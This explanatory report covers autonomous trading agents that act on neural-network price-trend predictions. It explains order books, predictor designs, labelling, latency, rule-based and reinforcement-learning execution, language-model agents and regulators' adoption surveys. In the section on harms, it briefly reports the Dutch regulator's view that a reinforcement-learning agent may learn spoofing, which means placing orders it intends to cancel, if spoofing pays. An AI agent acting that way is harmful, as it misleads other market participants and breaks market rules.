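# Autonomous Trading Agents That Rely on Neural-Network Market Predictions: How They Work, How They Fail and How They Could Be Assured

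## What these trading agents are and what safety means for them

An autonomous trading agent is a computer program that decides on and places orders in a financial market without a person approving each one. Many such programs follow rules written by a programmer. Others rely on a neural network, a statistical model that learns patterns from past data. The network serves as a trend predictor, classifying the coming price movement as up, down or stable. A decision rule, often a short piece of ordinary code, then uses the prediction to determine what order to place, if any. The horizon, meaning how far ahead the network predicts, can be a second or less.

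European Union law has a wider category, algorithmic trading, which covers trading with "limited or no human intervention". The law firm Macfarlanes explains that a trade still counts if people supervise the process, so long as an algorithm set individual parameters of the order. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reports that ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, regards professional trading without computer algorithms as the exception. A neural network adds a component whose errors nobody can find by reading the code, because its behaviour comes from the training data.

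### How an exchange matches orders

For each share or futures contract, an exchange keeps a limit order book, a list of waiting buy and sell orders by price and quantity. Here is an invented example for a single share.

| Side | Price (€) | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10.05 | 800 |
| Sell | 10.03 | 500 |
| Sell | 10.02 | 300 |
| Buy | 10.00 | 400 |
| Buy | 9.99 | 600 |
| Buy | 9.98 | 900 |

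Everything in the table is a limit order, which is an instruction to buy at no more, or sell at no less, than a stated price. It stays open until someone trades against it or its owner cancels it. The bid (€10.00) is the highest price at which anyone is waiting to buy, and the ask (€10.02) is the lowest at which anyone is waiting to sell. The spread is the gap between them, two cents. The mid-price is the average of the bid and ask, €10.01, and nobody in this book is offering to trade at that price.

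A market order is an instruction to trade at once at the best prices available. Suppose a buyer sends one for 500 shares. It takes all 300 at €10.02 and then 200 of those at €10.03, so the buyer pays €5,012, or €10.024 a share. The ask is now €10.03 and the mid-price €10.015. (Where several orders wait at the same price, most exchanges fill the oldest first.)

Trading immediately costs money. Someone who bought 300 shares from the original book at €10.02 and sold them straight back at €10.00 would lose €6, even if traders' view of the share had not changed. The order for 500 also raised the mid-price, which many trend predictors try to forecast, by half a cent.

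### What the neural network puts out

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A trend predictor might take the prices and quantities in the book above, together with those from the preceding seconds, and return up, stable or down. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on the result. The last layer gives each class a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 1. If they are 0.55 for up, 0.30 for stable and 0.15 for down, the prediction is up. A training procedure sets the weights by running through past examples with known outcomes and gradually adjusting the weights to bring the network's answers closer to the correct ones.

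Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) point out in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* that the probabilities a neural network reports are typically poor estimates of the true ones. When a network gives a price rise a probability of 0.55, the price may not rise 55 times in 100. A developer has to measure the network's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often its predictions turn out right, and usually has to correct it.

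To see what kinds of mistake a predictor makes, developers count them in a confusion matrix. This one, also invented, covers 1,000 predictions.

| True movement | Predicted down | Predicted stable | Predicted up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Stable | 60 | 480 | 60 |
| Up | 20 | 70 | 110 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal, 690 of them, which makes an accuracy of 69%. That sounds better than it is, since a predictor that always answered "stable" would reach 60%. The F1-score is harder to flatter. For the class "up", precision is the share of "up" predictions that were right (110 of 190, or 0.58), and recall is the share of true rises that the predictor caught (110 of 200, or 0.55). The F1-score combines them:

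F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.56

Averaged over the three classes, the predictor in the table scores 0.62. The one that always answers "stable" scores 0.25.

Neither accuracy nor F1 measures profit or loss. Of the 190 "up" predictions, 60 were followed by no real price movement, so an agent that bought on them would have lost the spread. Another 20 were followed by a fall, and buying on those would have lost more. The F1-score for "up" counts both errors equally. The 70 rises that the predictor misclassified as stability also lower the score, although an agent that stayed out of the market then would have missed only a possible gain.

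### The loop, and the comparison with robots

A trading agent repeats a cycle of perceiving, deciding, acting and observing. It reads the order book and computes inputs for the predictor, which classifies them. The agent applies a decision rule to the classification and sends an order or a cancellation to the exchange. It then learns whether anyone traded with it and reads the book again, now changed by its own order.

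The Dutch regulator AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023) gives a simple example of a program that sends a buy order if one of its functions predicts that the price will be higher a second from now. That function could be a rule of thumb from experienced traders, such as that a share which has gained more than 1% in ten seconds will keep rising, or it could be a trained model with a thousand inputs. The line of code that sends the order is the same in both cases. The AFM contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which *action* works best, and the programmer does not know beforehand which one it will take. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on language models as running a similar loop of perceiving, reasoning, executing and learning from the outcome.

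Calinescu and colleagues list trading agents, self-driving cars and a robot that draws blood as systems whose decisions depend on neural-network classifiers. Their running example is a mobile robot that travels between waypoints. At each waypoint, a two-class network uses the position and motion of another moving object to predict whether the robot is on a collision course, and a controller then sends the robot on or makes it wait. The robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of finishing its journey without a collision, and should preferably finish quickly. They evaluated DeepDECS, their proposed method for designing such controllers, in simulation on this robot and on a system for keeping drivers attentive. Finance is a motivating example in the paper, which includes no trading experiment.

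Much of the comparison holds. A falling price corresponds to a collision course, and not buying corresponds to waiting. In both systems, ordinary software has to act on the output of a fallible classifier. Both also have the same gap in assurance. Calinescu and colleagues observe that the long-established methods for verifying software do not apply to neural networks, and that the methods made for networks mostly check whether changes in the input alter the output. A network can pass such a check while the system that uses it still behaves badly.

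The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a correct prediction. Whether a price is trending depends on the price, horizon and threshold a designer picks, whereas a robot's collision with an obstacle doesn't depend on such choices. The market order above raised the mid-price from €10.01 to €10.015, or about 0.05%. That is "up" with a threshold of 0.02% but "stable" with a threshold of 0.1%. Two predictors with identical F1-scores may therefore have learned quite different things, and one of them may be useless to a trader.

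A trading firm can check its agent's predictions more easily than a robot builder can. An agent that predicts the price one second ahead can check its prediction one second later, whether or not it traded. A robot that waited at a waypoint may never find out whether continuing would have caused a collision. The trading firm can therefore collect thousands of checked predictions in a day and notice when errors begin to accumulate. But each check comes after the agent has sent any order based on that prediction, and if the agent did trade, the price used for the check already includes the effect of its own order.

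Other traders also respond to what the agent does. The difference from driving is partly one of degree, because drivers also react to the cars around them. But drivers want to avoid a crash, while whoever takes the other side of the agent's trade may gain directly from its mistake. The AFM points out that firms working with similar data can infer which inputs drive a rival's predictions and could use that knowledge to steer the rival's trading.

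This difference probably matters most for assurance. DeepDECS starts by measuring a predictor's errors on test data representative of the conditions in which the system will work. That requirement is demanding but reasonable for a warehouse. In a market, error rates from past data hold only while other traders keep behaving as they did, and some of them have a motive to change.

### Three kinds of harm

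"Safe" can mean several things for a trading agent, and they come apart in practice.

The most familiar harm is loss to the firm or its clients. An agent may repeatedly buy on false predictions that the price will rise, paying the spread each time, or build a large position just before the price reverses. A common measure of loss is drawdown, the fall in an account's value from its previous peak. A proprietary trading firm risks its own capital, while an asset manager risks mostly its clients' money.

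Market disorder harms other participants. In the order book above, a faulty agent's market order to buy 1,600 shares would take every sell order and leave the share with no ask. EU rules on pre-trade controls are meant to prevent erroneous orders and system malfunctions that could trigger disorderly conditions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's (2026) summary of ESMA's guidance. Disorder can also arise without a malfunction. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) warns that models can amplify one another's behaviour even when each firm follows sound practice.

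Unlawful conduct is a separate matter, and the standard example is spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them so that others see demand that does not exist. Somebody who adds an order for 5,000 shares at €9.99 to the book above, and withdraws it before anyone can sell to them, makes the buying side look much larger than it is. The AFM sees no reason to assume that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will not learn to spoof if spoofing is profitable. The firms it questioned did not think that models that only predict prices add to this risk, as long as the actions based on their predictions are few and hard-coded.

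Evidence that an agent is safe in one of these senses is weak evidence about the others. A limit on losses won't stop a spoofing agent that keeps making money, and an agent can lose a large sum in a busy market without disturbing other traders or breaking any rules.

### How widely firms use machine learning, and how much it decides

The most direct evidence of live use is somewhat dated and comes from the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, which questioned four major high-frequency proprietary trading firms in 2022. *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* reports that 80% to 100% of the firms' algorithms for trading shares and futures used machine learning. The AFM warned against treating the sample as representative of high-frequency trading. It also counted methods ranging from linear regression to neural networks as machine learning, so the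 figure doesn't show how many algorithms used neural networks. The models predicted prices, mainly from order-book data, and the actions that followed were hard-coded. None of the firms used reinforcement learning in its trading algorithms.

A later survey covers more firms in less depth. AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) reports on 323 institutions that the regulator questioned in the first half of 2025. Of 36 proprietary traders, 26 used AI or planned to within a year. Of those 26, about 16 (62%) used it to predict prices and about 17 (65%) used it to tune the parameters of trading algorithms.

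The European figures look very different. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports on a survey from the third quarter of 2025, with 728 responses and 836 uses of AI, of which ten were algorithmic trading and three high-frequency trading. Much of the gap comes from who answered and what ESMA asked. Only eight respondents were Dutch, and at least 63% had fewer than 50 staff. ESMA also asked each firm for no more than three principal uses, as Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* notes, so a firm with a hundred predictors could enter them as one item or leave them out. A few days before it presented these numbers, ESMA (2026) had referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading.

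French figures show the same pattern as ESMA's. In *The use of AI by financial market participants in France* (2026), by the French regulator AMF, 90% of 69 financial entities used AI or planned to, but only 1% of the 106 uses they described applied directly to investment services. This is hardly independent confirmation, because the AMF collected the answers in partnership with ESMA.

The sources agree more closely on autonomy. Only 5% of the uses in ESMA's survey had high autonomy, with the human "out of the loop". In the Dutch survey, 78% of all institutions had no plans to introduce AI agents within twelve months. The AFM wrote in April 2026 that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is "not widespread". The Financial Markets Standards Board, a private body of market participants, had reached a similar view in February. According to *AI in Markets* (Lambert, 2026), it found that AI was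 more embedded in firms' processes but not yet operating autonomously in market-facing settings. In November 2026 traders still called agentic traders "a long way off", citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Traders have a stake in whether software replaces them, which may bias their judgement.

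These statements do not contradict the Dutch finding of 2022, because the meaning of "agent" has changed. ESMA defines AI agents as language models with access to external tools. By that definition, a program that buys a thousand times a day based on a small neural network's predictions is not an AI agent, even though no person approves its orders. At least in the firms the AFM examined, people still decide in advance what such a program may do with a prediction.

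Marketing makes it even harder to tell how firms use AI in trading. Alexander and Xiao (2026) argue in *An agentic bank?* that claims of AI adoption deserve "a pinch of salt" because there is no clear definition and no way to gauge the return. The AFM lists "AI-washing", the exaggeration of a firm's use of AI, among the risks to investors. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, writes that deep learning "has left the lab and moved onto the trading floor", but its summary gives no number of firms. Some products that connect AI to trading still keep a person in charge. In August 2026, Finance Magnates reported, the technology firm Your Bourse opened its trade server to AI systems that can hedge and close positions with human confirmation.

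The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an adoption rate of around 75%, but that figure covers the whole financial sector, not trading in particular. It comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The Stack reported that about 2% of AI uses in the same survey involved fully autonomous decisions. A new round of the survey closed on 31 July 2026, with results due by the end of the year, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026).

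## How a neural network predicts a market trend

A trend predictor's input is a table of numbers. *DeepLOB* (Zhang, Zohren and Roberts, 2018) used a layout that many later designers have kept. Each row is a snapshot of the order book. It holds the ten best selling prices and the ten best buying prices, with the number of shares waiting at each price, 40 numbers in all. The network receives the 100 most recent snapshots at once, so the table has 100 rows and 40 columns. For the example book in the previous section, a row would begin 10.02, 300, 10.00, 400 (the best selling price and its quantity, then the best buying price and its quantity) and continue with 10.03, 500, 9.99, 600.

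The table covers less time when the market is busier. The order books of the five London shares that Zhang and colleagues studied changed every 0.19 seconds on average in 2017, so 100 snapshots covered about 19 seconds. Other designers record the book less often. *TLOB* (Berti and Kasneci, 2025) took a snapshot of the order books for Tesla and Intel after every 500 shares traded. *Event History Over Scale* (Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues, 2026) took one after every ten changes to the book. With that method, a horizon of ten steps lasts about half a second for Apple shares, five seconds for Bank of America and two minutes for contracts on a European electricity exchange.

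Lucchese, Pakkanen and Veraart (2023), in *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets*, defend measuring time in events because more happens in 100 milliseconds in a busy share than in a quiet one, though they accept that this measure may be hard to use in trading. They also object to arranging the table's columns by price level, because a tiny order can change much of a row. If somebody offers a single share at €10.04 in the example book, where nobody was selling at that price, the 800 shares at €10.05 move from the third level to the fourth, and every deeper selling price moves with them. Lucchese and colleagues instead record how many shares are waiting at each fixed distance from the mid-price, so the new order changes only one entry, from 0 to 1. In their experiments on Nasdaq shares, performance depended strongly on how the order book was represented.

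### Bringing prices and quantities to one scale

The columns differ greatly in size. Zhong, Lin and Yang (2025), in *Representation Learning of Limit Order Book*, note that prices may range over a few cents or dollars while quantities run from hundreds of shares to millions, and that a model may then give some columns too much weight. Normalisation converts each column to a common scale. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the column's average over the previous five days and divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary:

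normalised value = (value − average) / standard deviation

If the best selling price averaged €9.90 over those days with a standard deviation of €0.10, a price of €10.02 becomes 1.2. If the quantity offered at the best selling price averaged 500 shares with a standard deviation of 400, a quantity of 300 shares becomes −0.5.

The five days must be in the past. An average over the whole year would include prices that no trader knew at the time, so the predictor might score better in tests than it could in live trading. An average fixed at the start of the year would also fail, because a share that climbed from €10 to €15 would produce inputs far outside the training data. Even the five-day average lags behind a sudden jump. If the share in the example opened at €10.40 one morning, its normalised price would be 5. Berti and Kasneci's network therefore begins with a layer that adapts the scaling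 to the data it is processing.

### How the designer defines a trend

During training, the network needs a correct answer for each table. No exchange records whether a price was trending, so the designer works out the answer from the prices that followed. Comparing the present mid-price with the mid-price at a single later moment gives erratic answers, because the mid-price keeps flickering by small amounts. The creators of FI-2010, a public dataset covering five Finnish shares over ten trading days in June 2010, averaged the next k mid-prices instead:

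change = (average of the next k mid-prices − present mid-price) / present mid-price

The label is "up" if the change exceeds a chosen threshold, "down" if it lies below minus the threshold, and "stable" otherwise.

Suppose the mid-price is 100.00 and the next five mid-prices are 100.01, 100.03, 100.04, 100.05 and 100.07. Their average is 100.04, a change of 0.04%. This change counts as "up" with a threshold of 0.02% but "stable" with a threshold of 0.05%. Other rules give different labels for the same prices. For the last row of this table, suppose also that the previous five mid-prices averaged 100.03, so the price had recently dipped.

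| What the designer compares | Change | Label at 0.02% | Label at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the next five with the present price | 0.04% | Up | Stable |
| Fifth price with the present price | 0.07% | Up | Up |
| Average of the next five with the average of the previous five | 0.01% | Stable | Stable |

So the designer partly decides what the network learns to recognise. Zhang and colleagues averaged both past and future prices for their London data. Averaging only future prices gave labels that switched back and forth, and an agent following them would have made many needless trades. But averaging both can hide a real rebound, as the last row shows. Berti and Kasneci criticise both averaging rules for making the number of prices in the average equal to the horizon, which gives short horizons too little smoothing and long ones too much. Their own rule lets the designer set the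 number of prices and the horizon separately.

Designers usually pick the threshold to make the three classes similar in size, which helps training but is unrelated to the cost of a trade. Berti and Kasneci tried setting it to the average spread, which in January 2015 was 16 cents for Tesla and one cent for Intel. With this threshold, 99.99% of Intel's price movements would have counted as stable, as would 99% of Tesla's at the shorter horizons. For these two shares, a good F1-score on the usual labels therefore mostly reflects skill at predicting movements smaller than the cost of trading immediately. *Deep limit order book forecasting* similarly concludes, for a varied set of Nasdaq shares, that high forecasting power need not yield signals a trader can act on.

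A threshold can also depend on information from the future. Schaurecker and colleagues set theirs to half the average size of the price changes over the whole test period, which nobody could know until the period ended. They point this out and warn against treating their absolute scores as achievable in live use. The comparison between models is still fair because they all used the same labels.

### DeepLOB, layer by layer

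DeepLOB has convolutional layers, a recurrent layer and an output layer. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the table and computes the same weighted sum at every position. This lets the network detect a pattern wherever it occurs in the last 100 snapshots of the order book, just as an image-recognition network can detect an edge anywhere in a picture.

The first filters are two columns wide, so each covers the price and quantity at one level. They move two columns at a time, because a step of one column would also pair a quantity with the next price. This reduces the 40 columns to 20. The next filters combine the selling and buying sides of each level, which leaves ten columns, and a filter ten columns wide then merges all the levels into one column. Each layer applies many filters in parallel, so the network produces a set of different summaries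 of each snapshot.

Zhang and colleagues liken the result of the second step to the micro-price, a refinement of the mid-price that takes account of the quantities on each side:

I = quantity at the bid / (quantity at the bid + quantity at the ask)

micro-price = I × ask + (1 − I) × bid

In the example book, I is 400 / 700, or 0.57, and the micro-price is €10.0114, slightly above the mid-price of €10.01. The idea is that the side with fewer waiting shares is likely to run out first, and here that is the selling side. Zhang and colleagues call the imbalance between the two sides a very strong indicator of the next price move. (A filter computes a weighted sum and can only approximate this formula, which divides one quantity by another.)

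Further filters work along the time axis. In a part called the Inception Module, filters spanning three and five snapshots run side by side. Traders have long used moving averages of different lengths in a similar way, but they have to choose both the lengths and the weights by hand, while the network's weights are set by training.

The recurrent layer is a long short-term memory, or LSTM. It processes the 100 time steps in order and carries 64 numbers from each step to the next. Trained weights control how much old information stays and how much new information enters. The layer can therefore distinguish a queue that has been shrinking for ten seconds from one that shrank and recovered. The layer also keeps the network small. DeepLOB has about 60,000 weights, or parameters, while an ordinary layer connecting every input to 64 units would have needed more than 630,000.

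The output layer computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 1.3 for up, 0.7 for stable and 0 for down become 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the probabilities in the previous section's example. During training, the penalty for each prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct class. In the example, the penalty is 0.60 if the price went up and 1.90 if it went down. Training adjusts all the layers together to reduce the average penalty, known as the loss.

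Zhang and colleagues tested the network on recorded market data. On FI-2010, its F1-score was 0.83 at the shortest horizon. On three months of London data from late 2017, it scored 0.70 at 20 events ahead, 0.63 at 50 and 0.61 at 100. The London classes were roughly equal in size, so a predictor that always gave the same answer would have scored about 0.17. The London figures deserve more weight because FI-2010 is short and comes from a less liquid market, but they are hard to compare with other results. In a later benchmark that Berti and Kasneci cite, the same design scored only 0.71 on FI-2010 at the shortest horizon.

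### Transformers and the return of simple networks

An LSTM has to carry information from an early snapshot through every later step, and it loses some of it. A transformer avoids this with attention. For each snapshot, it computes weights over all the snapshots in the table, based on their contents, and takes a weighted average. A snapshot from 15 seconds ago can then influence the result as directly as the latest one. *Transformers for limit order books* (2020), an early attempt, kept convolutional layers for the first stage and replaced the LSTM with attention.

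Berti and Kasneci's TLOB applies attention in two directions. One set of layers relates snapshots to one another, and another relates the columns, such as the quantity at the best bid and the quantity three levels deeper. When they removed either set and kept the total number of layers the same, scores on FI-2010 fell.

The TLOB paper also presents a simpler network, MLPLOB, which has no attention. It multiplies the input table by weights that stay fixed after training, first across the columns and then across time. On FI-2010, the two networks performed almost equally, with F1-scores between 0.82 and 0.93 depending on the horizon. On Intel data from 2015, MLPLOB was slightly ahead at the shortest horizon (0.81 against 0.80), while TLOB was clearly ahead at the longest (0.50 against 0.43). DeepLOB scored 0.68 and 0.30 at those two horizons. Attention seems to help at long horizons, where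 every model does worst.

### From snapshots to individual messages

A series of snapshots omits some of what happened between them. If the quantity at the best ask drops from 300 shares to 100, a buyer may have bought 200 shares or a seller may have withdrawn them, and the two cases suggest different things about where the price is going. Many exchanges also sell the underlying stream of messages, which lists each new order, cancellation and trade separately and can be used to rebuild the snapshots.

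*LOBERT* (Linna, Iosifidis and colleagues, 2025) treats the stream of messages somewhat like text. It represents each message with one token, the unit that a language model processes, whereas earlier systems used more than 20 tokens per message. Each token comes from a vocabulary of 293 and might stand for "new sell order, far from the best price, medium quantity". The network also receives the exact price, quantity and time since the last message, each on a compressed scale. Instead of using the five-day average, LOBERT expresses the price as a distance from the best price on the opposite side, measured in ticks, the smallest price steps the exchange allows.

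Linna and colleagues first trained the network to fill in hidden messages, using 470 million messages about four Nasdaq shares from 2015, and then to predict price direction. Its F1-score was 0.51 for predictions ten messages ahead, compared with 0.44 for DeepLOB. At 100 messages, both scored 0.55. Labelling also matters here, because their formula gives a threshold of zero at ten messages, so any change in the average price counted as a movement.

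Much larger message models exist, but they predict the next order event rather than the price trend. One is *TradeFM* (Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues, 2026), a transformer with 524 million parameters trained on more than 9,000 US shares. It chooses among 16,384 combinations of type, side, price, quantity and timing, and the J.P. Morgan team runs it inside a market simulator. To get a price trend from such a model, a trader would have to generate future orders one after another and calculate the resulting price. Linna and colleagues consider this far too slow for live trading.

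It is also unclear what these models learn from real markets, because nobody knows the process that generates real orders. In *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, Acero (2026) avoided this problem by training transformers on simulated order flow with known settings. Their predictions were extremely close to the best possible from the available data, and a linear formula could recover the simulated market's hidden state from the network's internal values. This is good evidence that a transformer can infer hidden market conditions from order messages when such conditions exist and follow fixed rules, which may not be the case in real markets.

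### Size, computing time and accuracy

Schaurecker and colleagues made the most useful recent comparison, because they ran old and new designs on the same recorded data with the same labels. Their MBOFormer is a transformer with only 7,203 parameters that uses the last 128 order messages as input. MBOFusion adds a summary of slower-changing market conditions, such as volatility and the average spread. The other models, including an older and very small network called BiNCTABL, work mainly from snapshots. The F1-scores below are for Apple shares in September 2024, and the times are for a single prediction on one thread of a laptop processor.

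| Model | Parameters | Median time (ms) | F1, 10 steps | F1, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiNCTABL | 11,400 | 0.19 | 0.652 | 0.388 |
| TLOB, small | 7,200 | 0.30 | 0.656 | 0.395 |
| MBOFormer | 7,200 | 0.48 | 0.665 | 0.397 |
| MBOFusion | 14,400 | 0.53 | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| TLOB, large | 1.2 million | 2.46 | 0.653 | 0.391 |
| DeepLOB | 144,000 | 3.47 | 0.641 | 0.342 |
| MLPLOB | 3.1 million | 3.90 | 0.657 | 0.344 |

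Making TLOB more than 160 times larger did not improve it on Apple. Across three markets and four horizons, one of the two message models had the best average score in 11 of 12 cases. Ten steps ahead, the lead was 0.038 on the electricity exchange, 0.009 on Apple and 0.002 on Bank of America, which is too little to matter much. The horizon matters far more than the choice of model, as the last two columns show.

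Hedges (2026), in *The Inference-Compute Frontier for Limit Order Book Prediction*, seems at first to contradict this. Using FI-2010, Hedges took the lowest loss that small models (mostly decision trees) achieved for a given amount of computing work C, and fitted a curve to it:

loss = L + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss that would remain however much computation was used, A sets the scale, and α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as computation increases. The curve then predicted fairly well the best losses of neural networks that needed 56 to 2,515 times as much computation. More computation did help, but α averaged only 0.03 to 0.09 depending on the horizon, so doubling the computation removes about 2% to 6% of the loss above L. Extending the networks' input from 64 snapshots to 128 improved the best result in 2 of 40 tests, and extending it to 256 improved none.

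The two findings are compatible, because even the tiny MBOFormer uses several times as much computation per prediction as the largest models Hedges used to fit the curve. Very small models probably lose accuracy, but above a modest size, the choice of input seems to matter more than the number of parameters.

A model's parameter count is also a poor guide to its speed. MBOFormer and the small TLOB are the same size, but MBOFormer takes 60% longer because its input is longer. In Hedges's tests, one decision-tree program did 23 times as much counted work as another, yet finished in a fifteenth of the time. Published times vary widely even for a single design. For DeepLOB, Zhang and colleagues reported 0.25 milliseconds, Berti and Kasneci 1.3, and Schaurecker and colleagues 3.5. The hardware differed, and the later versions had more than twice as many parameters. A firm therefore has to time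 the predictor on its own machines.

### Why milliseconds matter

A delay of four milliseconds matters even when the horizon is half a second, because earlier orders have priority and other traders' programs work from the same data. Suppose a predictor correctly forecasts a rise in the example book. An agent that reacts first buys the 300 shares at €10.02, while one that reacts a moment later pays €10.03, and the extra cent is half the original spread. The seller at €10.02 may also be trying to cancel before anyone buys.

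Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *In-Network Market Prediction Using Machine Learning and Limit Order Books*, cite internal delays measured in microseconds for high-frequency trading systems that don't use machine learning. To get a predictor near that speed, they moved it from the server to a network switch, the device that forwards the exchange's data. The switch rebuilt the order book and made its prediction within microseconds.

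Predictions made on the switch were less accurate. The switch had room for only three price levels instead of ten, and for four shallow decision trees where the server ran up to 300 deep ones. It did not run neural networks. On recorded data for three Nasdaq shares from a single day in 2020, the F1-score of one tree-based method fell from 0.56 to 0.55 for an energy company, but from 0.59 to 0.45 for a utility and from 0.51 to 0.34 for a drug maker. Recurrent neural networks on the server reached 0.71 to 0.78. Hong and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by letting the switch handle the cases its model classified with high confidence and forwarding the rest to a server. The switch then handled about 45% of the traffic, and the error rate changed by around 3% on average compared with using the server alone.

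TLOB's 2.2 milliseconds may be fast enough for high-frequency trading, as Berti and Kasneci believe, if the strategy's advantage lasts for seconds. In a race for one mispriced order, though, TLOB would almost always lose to a rival that reacts in microseconds. Published times also tend to understate the full delay. Schaurecker and colleagues' times exclude preparing the data and carrying out the decision. Medians also don't show how long the slowest predictions take. One of Hedges's networks had a median of 1.6 milliseconds, but one prediction in a hundred took about 3 milliseconds or longer.

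### Predictors that use daily prices or news

A predictor that works on daily closing prices has hours to compute its answer but little data to learn from. Ten years of trading give about 2,500 daily prices for a share, whereas each London share in Zhang and colleagues' data produced about 150,000 order-book changes in a single day. Neighbouring order-book snapshots overlap almost completely, so the advantage is smaller than the difference in counts. Daily prices may also be less predictable. Linna and colleagues write that markets should in principle be unpredictable except at the very shortest horizons.

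A news-based predictor starts from an article or headline instead of a table of prices. A language model converts the words into a score for how favourable the news is to a company, or into a list of numbers for a classifier to use. The designer still chooses a horizon and a threshold, but must also decide when to start measuring the price change, because the price may have moved before the article appeared. Testing on past data is riskier than with order books, because the language model's training text may include later reports about the same company, in which case the model may already contain the outcome it is supposed to predict.

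## How a prediction becomes an order

If a trend predictor gives a price rise a probability of 0.55, the agent must still decide whether to buy, how many shares to buy, at what price, and when to sell them. Developers handle these choices in one of three ways: they write a fixed rule, train a second model by reinforcement learning, or give the decision to a language model that can call predictors as tools. Errors enter at a different point in each design, but the trading costs are the same for all three.

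### Fixed rules

Briola, Bartolucci and Aste describe a minimal trading rule in *Deep limit order book forecasting*. The agent buys at the first "up" and keeps its position while the prediction is "stable". At the first "down", it sells what it holds and opens a short position by selling borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less. At the next "up", it closes the short position and buys again.

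Anyone can read such a rule and list in advance every action it allows. Its weakness is that it does nothing to reduce the cost of the predictor's mistakes. Suppose an agent holds 100 shares in the example book from the first section, with a bid of €10.00 and an ask of €10.02, and a single false "down" interrupts a run of "up" predictions. The agent sells 200 shares at the bid, 100 to close its position and 100 to go short, and a moment later buys 200 at the ask. It has lost €4 on a position worth about €1,000, although traders' view of the share never changed.

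Programmers therefore add conditions, such as a minimum probability or a minimum holding time. Somebody has to choose these numbers, usually from past data. A minimum probability only helps if the network's probabilities match how often its predictions come true.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward after each action. It learns a policy, which is a function from situations to actions. Nagy, Calliess and Zohren (2023), in *Asynchronous Deep Double Duelling Q-Learning for Trading-Signal Execution*, trained such a policy to turn a price signal into limit orders.

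One experiment studied this step separately from prediction by using an artificial signal instead of a predictor. Adding noise to the true average price over the next ten seconds gave probabilities that the price would fall, stay stable or rise, and the quality of these probabilities could be controlled. The simulator replayed recorded Nasdaq messages for Apple shares and inserted the agent's orders among them. Every tenth of a second, the agent could place an order to buy or sell one share at the bid, the mid-price or the ask, or do nothing. Its position was limited to ten shares, long or short. Early in training, part of the reward was a bonus for holding a position in the direction of the signal. The bonus then shrank until profit made up nearly all of the reward.

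Nagy and colleagues compared the policy with a fixed rule that received the same signal. The rule traded immediately, paying the spread, whenever "up" or "down" had the highest probability, and it unwound its position with waiting orders when the signal turned neutral. They trained the policy on the first trading hour of each day from January to mid-May 2012 and tested it on 31 later days. The policy's cumulative return was 15 to 32 percentage points higher than the rule's, depending on how noisy the signal was. With the noisiest signal, the rule lost money and the policy roughly broke even.

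The policy had apparently learned how far to rely on the signal, since it traded more when the signal was better. The fixed rule traded less, because a better signal changed direction less often. The policy also learned some habits that are harder to explain. For example, at the middle noise level it placed 53% of its buy orders at the mid-price, which saves part of the spread, but 95% of its sell orders at the bid, which saves none of it.

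When Nagy and colleagues repeated the experiment on data from 2022, the policy again beat the rule at low and medium noise. At high noise it lost about as much as the rule. It would have done better by doing nothing, which was one of its seven actions, but it never learned to. This kind of error is characteristic of the design, because a trained policy can have faults that nobody wrote and that nobody can see by reading it.

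The results also come from a favourable setting. Artificial noise follows the same pattern every day, whereas a real predictor's errors may cluster on the days when prices move most. The traders in the simulator were recorded, so they could not react to the agent. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) used simulated traders who respond to imbalances in the book. Its learned policy also beat standard strategies, though the researchers wrote the rules those traders follow. *DeepTraderX* (Cismaru, 2024) uses a single network to set an order price directly from the state of the book, having trained it on the prices other trading programs chose. The network matched or beat many of those programs in a simulated exchange, but that exchange does not simulate losses, so the experiment can't show how much the network would lose when it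 is wrong.

### Language-model agents

*PredictionMarketBench* (2026) tests language models on replays of prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcome of events. Every five minutes, a program gives the model a short text listing its cash, its positions, the best current prices and the time left until the contract pays out. The model can reply with tool calls, which are structured requests to fetch data or to place or cancel an order, or it can make none. The loop would be the same for shares. In some trading systems, the tools include predictors. The survey *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (2026) lists ElliottAgents among the systems that can call statistical or machine-learning models.

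A trend predictor's output then becomes one line of text among many. The language model may give it too much or too little weight, misread it, or never request it, and the order it writes may not follow from the reasons it gives. Ordinary software can catch some of this. In a worked example from *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), an agent in a simulated market judges an asset too expensive and submits an order to sell four units at no less than 106.30. The simulator checks that four is within the limit of eight and that the agent owns enough. It then deducts half of the 0.12% spread and another 0.02% for the order's effect on the price, arrives at 106.34, and fills the order. These checks concern the order's form and size, so they would also have passed if the asset had been cheap.

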